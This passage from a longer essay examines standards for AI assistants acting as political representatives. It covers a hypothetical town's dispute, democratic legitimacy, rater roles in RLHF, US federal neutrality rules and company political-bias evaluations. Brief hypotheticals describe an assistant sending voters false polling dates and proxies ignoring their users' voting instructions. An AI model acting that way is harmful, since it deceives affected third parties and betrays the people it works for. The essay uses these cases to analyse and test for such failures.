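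The comparison with religion also supports a limit on users' freedom. Sadurski argues that if nothing restrained claims to religious freedom, the state could endorse religious beliefs and ceremonies almost without limit, which would be intolerable for non-believers and would threaten minority faiths. A democratic minimum would give people other than the user some similar protection.

Finally, pluralists can tell Dora to propose her rule to the council. If she wins, the law can require every assistant to give opponents a hearing, and pluralists can accept it as a rule that protects other people. They would still deny that Ana's assistant had represented her badly when it didn't give opponents a hearing. The town would then require the conduct Dora wanted without adopting her idea of representation.

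### Who decides how to choose

Pluralists can't avoid taking sides by letting the residents choose the standard, because someone has to decide how they will choose. Letting each resident pick a standard for their own assistant decides against Dora before anyone chooses, while a town vote on a single standard takes away the individual control Ana wanted. A vote on whether to choose individually or together would itself be a collective choice.

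The regress arises because people disagree about procedures and values as well as policies. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) extends reasonable disagreement to the metanormative level, including which kinds of norm should guide an AI system. For example, taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally acceptable but illegal, and someone has to decide how much morality and legality each count. Appealing to neutrality doesn't help, because the principle stays indeterminate until people settle which deeper values justify it, as *Neutrality, Political* points out. Fisher and colleagues likewise recognise that choosing who sets the criteria for political bias is itself a political decision.

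Even if everyone accepted a vote, it might not produce a clear winner. *Justice After Identity* (2026) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 work on how hard it is to combine individual rankings while meeting several reasonable democratic conditions. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three standards for the town's assistants as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
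|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Delegate | Trustee | Fair hearing for opponents |
| Ben's | Trustee | Fair hearing for opponents | Delegate |
| Dora's | Fair hearing for opponents | Delegate | Trustee |

Two-thirds of residents prefer delegates to trustees, two-thirds prefer trustees to the fair hearing rule, and two-thirds prefer that rule to delegates. If the town first votes between delegates and trustees, then between the winner and the fair hearing rule, Dora's group gets its first choice. If it starts with trustees against the fair hearing rule, Ana's group does. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result.

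Individual choice avoids this cycle but makes the default setting important. Few investors took part when Vanguard offered them a choice of voting policy. If as few residents chose their assistants' settings, whoever set the default would choose the standard for almost everyone.

Supporters of a fixed standard face the same regress, since someone has to choose and interpret that standard. This would defeat their position only if a standard needed a neutral choice behind it at every level. *Justice After Identity* draws on Rawls to suggest that moral reasoning adjusts judgements, principles and background theories to one another instead of deducing everything from one basic rule. Human preferences count as evidence about how to align an AI system, but they are not the final standard.

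Pluralists may object that treating preferences only as evidence already rejects their position. But they also rely on a claim that isn't a preference, which is that users are entitled to say what counts as good service. They have to defend that claim by its reasons and results, as Dora does hers.

Since no starting point is neutral, the town has some reason to choose one it can change. If it begins with individual choice and a democratic minimum, Dora can campaign for a stricter rule, and a later council can repeal that rule if it works badly. This favours Ana at first, because her idea governs her assistant until Dora wins a vote, but both of them can still change the arrangement. The recent arrivals would have much less chance of reversing a decision that took away their vote.

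### What each standard is neutral between

Who benefits from neutrality depends on its purpose. Stray and colleagues say the purpose is to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides of a conflict, and their study assumed that each issue had two identifiable sides. That purpose gives a designer a reason to consult supporters and opponents of the closure, but not necessarily people in neither group.

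The table compares how each standard treats people and ideas, regardless of the effects. "Users and non-users" means whether people without an assistant get the same consideration as people with one.

| Standard | Policies | Roles for a representative | Ideas of democracy | Users and non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's policy views only | Neutral | Favours delegates | Favours representation as a private service | Favours users |
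| User's policy views and idea of representation | Neutral | Neutral between roles that concern only the user's own assistant | Favours representation as a private service | Favours users |
| Thin democratic standard | Neutral, except perhaps towards policies that attack equal standing | Neutral between delegates and trustees | Neutral on most disputes among democrats, but against people who reject equal standing | Neutral on voting and being heard |
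| Thick democratic standard | Against some policies, such as ending public funding for poorer candidates | Favours representatives who develop people's political judgement | Favours one contested idea of democracy | Neutral on a wider range of political goods |
| Equal approval | Neutral between the sides that the designer recognises | Doesn't choose between delegates and trustees | Favours a shared source of information that opponents can trust | Neutral only if non-users' ratings count equally |
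| Inclusion | Neutral between the views that qualify for a place | Doesn't choose between delegates and trustees | Favours a broad hearing over one-sided advocacy | Neutral only if non-users' views count equally |
| Democratic minimum plus user's view | Neutral within the minimum | Neutral within the minimum, between roles that concern only the user's own assistant | Favours private control above the minimum | Neutral on the minimum, but favours users beyond it |

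## Who sets the standard, and what the tests in use assume

Someone has to write the democratic minimum or decide that each user's own view will count. "Democratic" can describe the content of the rule they choose or the way they choose it, and a rule can be democratic in one sense but not the other.

### Democratic content and democratic procedure

Suppose the town has 100 adults, all of whom can vote, and 20 of them are recent arrivals. After an open debate, they vote 60 to 40 to require assistants to refuse recent arrivals' questions about council elections. The procedure is democratic, but the rule makes it harder for a fifth of the voters to take part in the next election.

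Suppose an engineer at the company that built the assistant adds a rule against misleading anyone about how to vote. She consults nobody, and no resident could remove her from her job. The rule is democratic in content because it protects equal voting, but the public had no part in making it.

A fixed democratic standard may therefore be one the public did not choose. The town could also vote to let each resident set the standard for their own assistant, so a user-relative standard can be chosen democratically.

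### Experts or the public

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum examine whether the public or experts should set the norms of AI systems. They start from the fact that nobody can prove which norms are right. A company that could prove it would be justified in imposing those norms on everyone. Without such proof, supporters of public control hope that giving people a say can justify imposing norms.

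They also argue that public control gives better results, because people may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts' biases may harm groups that had no say. But voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests, so supporters need evidence that public control leaves people better off. They can also cite the Condorcet jury theorem, though it could support using a large panel of experts too. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, while their argument began from doubt about whether there is one.

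Another argument concerns coercion. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer objects to eating animals. The developer may be coercing the user, with the assistant as the means. For this to favour the public over experts, four claims have to be true:

1. Developers can coerce users through an AI system's norms.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision about the norms would justify it.
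4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

The first claim depends on what alternatives the user has. A user who can easily buy the meat herself is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. Similarly, if a chatbot won't write Ana's speech, she can try another. She would have less choice if the council accepted votes from only one company's proxies. She could still vote in person, but that would be a heavy burden if ballots had hundreds of items.

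The second claim is that coercion is wrong unless justified, although the argument began from uncertainty about right and wrong. Supporters can reply that people are more certain of some moral claims than of others.

The third claim faces the regress about procedures, since even giving everyone an equal vote is a contested norm. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to regulate an AI system effectively. That is a serious problem if the public must write all the norms, but less serious if it democratically sets only a short list of minimum norms.

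Experts could resist the fourth claim by making sure that people can choose between systems with different norms, or by using a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness". This rule multiplies an option's value under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

For example, suppose an expert has 70% confidence in a view on which writing Carl's speech scores +10, and 30% in a view on which it scores −30. Refusing scores 0 on both. The weighted score for writing the speech is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the assistant should refuse, even though the expert thinks the view that favours writing it is more likely to be right. If the −30 were −20, the weighted score would be +1 and the assistant should help. The rule makes the expert's reasoning explicit, but Carl and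 the recent arrivals could still dispute every number.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input and preventing any one system or set of norms from becoming dominant.

Being able to choose between systems protects Ana from a developer's norms, but it could make things worse for the recent arrivals. With more assistants available, Carl is more likely to find one that will send out the wrong polling day, and the arrivals can't protect themselves by switching assistants. The case for public rules is therefore strongest where an assistant affects people who don't use it.

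### How much power to give the public

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general test. The moral case for a democratic decision is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. A rule about false polling days meets all three conditions. A rule about whether Ana's assistant acts as a delegate or a trustee meets them much less clearly, so the public has a better claim to set the minimum standard than to decide what goes beyond it.

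The same paper presents the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power a company, government or other authority has handed over:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Advises the authority |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
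| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when certain conditions arise |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen |

In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic trained a research model on an edited version of these principles and later used one of them to train a public model. Ovadya and colleagues say the project arguably reached level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for decisions about individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to be representative. The framework therefore assesses the quality of a process separately from its level, including whether participants are representative and well informed.

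The levels measure who has power over a decision, regardless of what is decided. The town's vote against the recent arrivals would be at level 3 if the company had to follow it.

### Whether democratic AI would impose one view

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about votes of this kind. He contrasts "pluralist democracy", which gives people control over how they are governed without letting them force one vision of the good life on each other, with "homogenizing democracy", which looks for the good majority's values and pushes everyone else to go along with them. (Pluralist democracy here is not the pluralist position on representation.) If a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim votes on everything anyone builds there, the Muslims seem unlikely to get their mosque.

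Masley sees the same impulse in calls for AI models to represent majority opinion. He writes that a model with the median American's views would be unsure about evolution, and that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively. He would prefer that communities with radically different beliefs have their own powerful models.

This is a strong objection to letting a majority choose the opinions that every assistant expresses. It is much weaker against a public vote on a short set of minimum rules, since a rule against giving false polling dates doesn't tell anyone what to believe. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should ideally decide most things about their own use of AI. They reserve democratic processes mainly for effects on society and other people, and for cases where people's immediate choices differ greatly from their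 considered ones. They add that switching between AI systems can be difficult, which limits individual choice.

Masley's alternative also leaves some people out. Twenty recent arrivals probably couldn't build a model, and having one wouldn't stop Carl's assistant from deceiving them. Until every community has its own model, companies choose the values of the models that most people use. Masley is happy with this where he thinks the companies are right and the public is wrong, but people who think the opposite have no reason to be happy with it.

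Masley's mosque example supports a limited fixed standard. A rule that the majority can't easily override protects the Muslim residents from their neighbours' votes. His argument gives the town a reason to prevent an ordinary vote from taking away residents' equal standing, but not a reason to leave assistants without common rules.

### Three roles for people who rate answers

Many developers use people's judgements to shape how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare possible answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles these people can have:

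- **Extension.** They apply the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider. If they disagree with the developer, it can simply overrule them.
- **Evidence.** They help the developer find something out. This could be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive.
- **Authority.** They have some right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow.

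The role affects how a developer should choose and check its raters. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences". They generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening for agreement makes sense for extension, but it would defeat the purpose of asking raters to speak for the public. On a 20-question test, a resident who disagreed with the company on six questions about voting rights would score 70% and might be turned away for views the company needed to hear.

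Coyne wrote about training general-purpose models, but the roles also help show what each standard for AI representatives would require of the people judging them.

| Standard | Role that fits |
|---|---|
| The user's own view | Users have authority over their own assistants; other people can give evidence, such as whether a vote matched an instruction |
| A democratic standard that holds whatever the public thinks | Raters extend a written rule to new cases, or give evidence about whether an assistant met it |
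| A democratic standard that the public chooses | A representative group has authority over its content |
| Equal approval or inclusion | Raters give evidence about what each side or group thinks |
| Democratic minimum plus the user's view | The public can have authority over the minimum, and the user has it over the rest |

In Coyne's account, a group of raters may speak for the public if it is random or representative. The user's authority in this table comes from the assistant acting on the user's behalf. Ana can therefore decide how her assistant should represent her, and even a perfectly representative group of strangers would not have that right.

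Confusing the roles can also hide who is responsible. If a company says the public chose its standard but removed raters who disagreed with it, the company made much of the choice itself. Coyne calls this misattribution.

For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends the authority model. One of his examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Using the authority model here seems risky, because a majority could vote to withhold an election result from everyone. Coyne also advises using different procedures for different kinds of judgement. That suggests a safer arrangement, in which a representative group decides how assistants handle disputes about values and evidence determines who won.

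### The White House order on neutral AI

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

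The standard mixes a default that is the same for every user with an exception that lets a model write a one-sided speech for someone who asks for it. The order also says vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The exception might therefore also allow a slanted model if users could easily find out about the slant.

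The order doesn't define neutrality between named sides. Its only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which makes the principle look like a rule against one side. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) left that example out when it restated the principle in December. Its guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets no score that a model must reach. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of political prompts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

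Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Without a common test or a pass mark, an agency can't easily compare vendors' claims of neutrality.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since moved away from the order's wording. The GSA's draft contract terms of March 2026 banned "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). By October the agency had removed most of that language, FedScoop reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The new terms took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*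 notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

The word "unsolicited" keeps the standard partly dependent on the user, because the same paragraph could pass or fail depending on whether the user asked for it. The meaning of "ideological" is less clear. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that the term could mean very different things to different people.

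Public comments seem to have influenced these terms, but GSA was free to ignore the comments. This resembles level 1 of the Democracy Levels, except that the commenters were companies and interest groups rather than a representative sample of the public.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

AI companies have published more precise tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing political sides. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

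- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get similarly deep, engaged and well-supported answers.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Even-handedness is the main measure. Anthropic ran some of the models with their standing instructions (the system prompt) and others without.

| Model | Even-handedness, November 2025 | System prompt |
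|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such instructions can make a substantial difference. This may have helped Claude against GPT-5, which had no system prompt, though Gemini had none either and scored highest. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model.

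The test applies the same grading rules whatever the user's politics. But a model scores well on its main measure by serving each user's request equally well, which is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment. The measure of opposing perspectives works against this because it favors answers that acknowledge the other side, and Ana might not want a speech full of concessions. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, the highest rate Anthropic reported.

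Neither measure directly checks whether an answer is true. The graders look for similarly strong evidence on both sides, which is a problem when one side has better evidence. If the traffic report gave good evidence that a closure would prevent accidents and weak evidence that it would hurt shops, two accurate essays might look uneven.

Anthropic also checked whether the result depended on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models graded consistently, but not that they graded correctly. In Coyne's terms, high agreement is a good sign when graders are applying one standard. If people disagree because they have different ideas of fairness, using a grader that removes the disagreement means choosing one of those ideas over the others.

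In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed about some pairs of answers in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. GPT-5 sometimes accepted these pairs as even-handed. This is especially relevant to AI representatives, because if Ana asked for a speech and got a polite summary of the debate, she could reasonably say that the assistant hadn't represented her.

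The scores also might not apply to products that other companies build with Claude. Anthropic lets those companies configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A firm selling partisan voting proxies could therefore use a model that scored high for even-handedness and instruct it to be much less even-handed.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the idea that a model's objectivity should be "invariant to prompt slant". The model may match a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

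- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing political questions without a good reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced more, especially when the slant was liberal. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

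OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so bias could be much more common among the political ones. If 1% of all answers were political, nearly 1% of those could show signs of bias and OpenAI's estimate would still be correct.

OpenAI's test is mixed, because it accepts a one-sided answer when the user requests one. Otherwise, its default is closer to uniform neutrality than Anthropic's. Suppose Ana asks why anyone would oppose saving lives by closing the street, and a shopkeeper asks why the council wants to destroy local business. OpenAI wants both to get the same balance of facts and arguments. An assistant that adopted each user's stance without saying so would lose points for amplifying it, even if both users were pleased.

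Each company defined bias itself, which is level 0 of the Democracy Levels, and had a model apply its definition, which is extension in Coyne's terms. Andrew Hall and two coauthors instead asked users which way the answers leaned. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left, and that a small change to the prompt could make many models seem more neutral. The users' ratings are evidence about public opinion and can show that a model has lost people's trust, but people can also see bias in an accurate answer they dislike.

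### Whether the agent represents its user

None of these tests measures whether an agent that acts for someone represents that person well. Suppose Ana tells her proxy to vote for the closure, a shopkeeper tells his to vote against it, and both proxies ignore their instructions and vote at random. The proxies favour neither side, but they are useless as delegates. The companies' tests would not detect this failure, because they grade written answers and don't compare an agent's votes with what its user wanted.

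A test of representation would first record what each user wants, including whether they want a delegate or a trustee. It would then let the agents act and compare the results for people on different sides. Suppose the town tries two voting systems with 50 supporters of the closure and 50 opponents, all of whom want delegates.

| System | Votes that match supporters' instructions | Votes that match opponents' instructions | Average |
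|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

System A carries out more people's instructions, while system B treats the two sides equally. An average would hide A's bias, and a test of even-handedness alone would hide that B gets a quarter of the votes wrong. Publishing only one of these figures therefore involves deciding which matters more.

The tests also leave out people who are affected by an assistant but don't use it. An assistant equally willing to send false polling dates to supporters and opponents of the closure would treat both sides equally. To catch it, an auditor would have to check its messages and whether the recipients could still vote.
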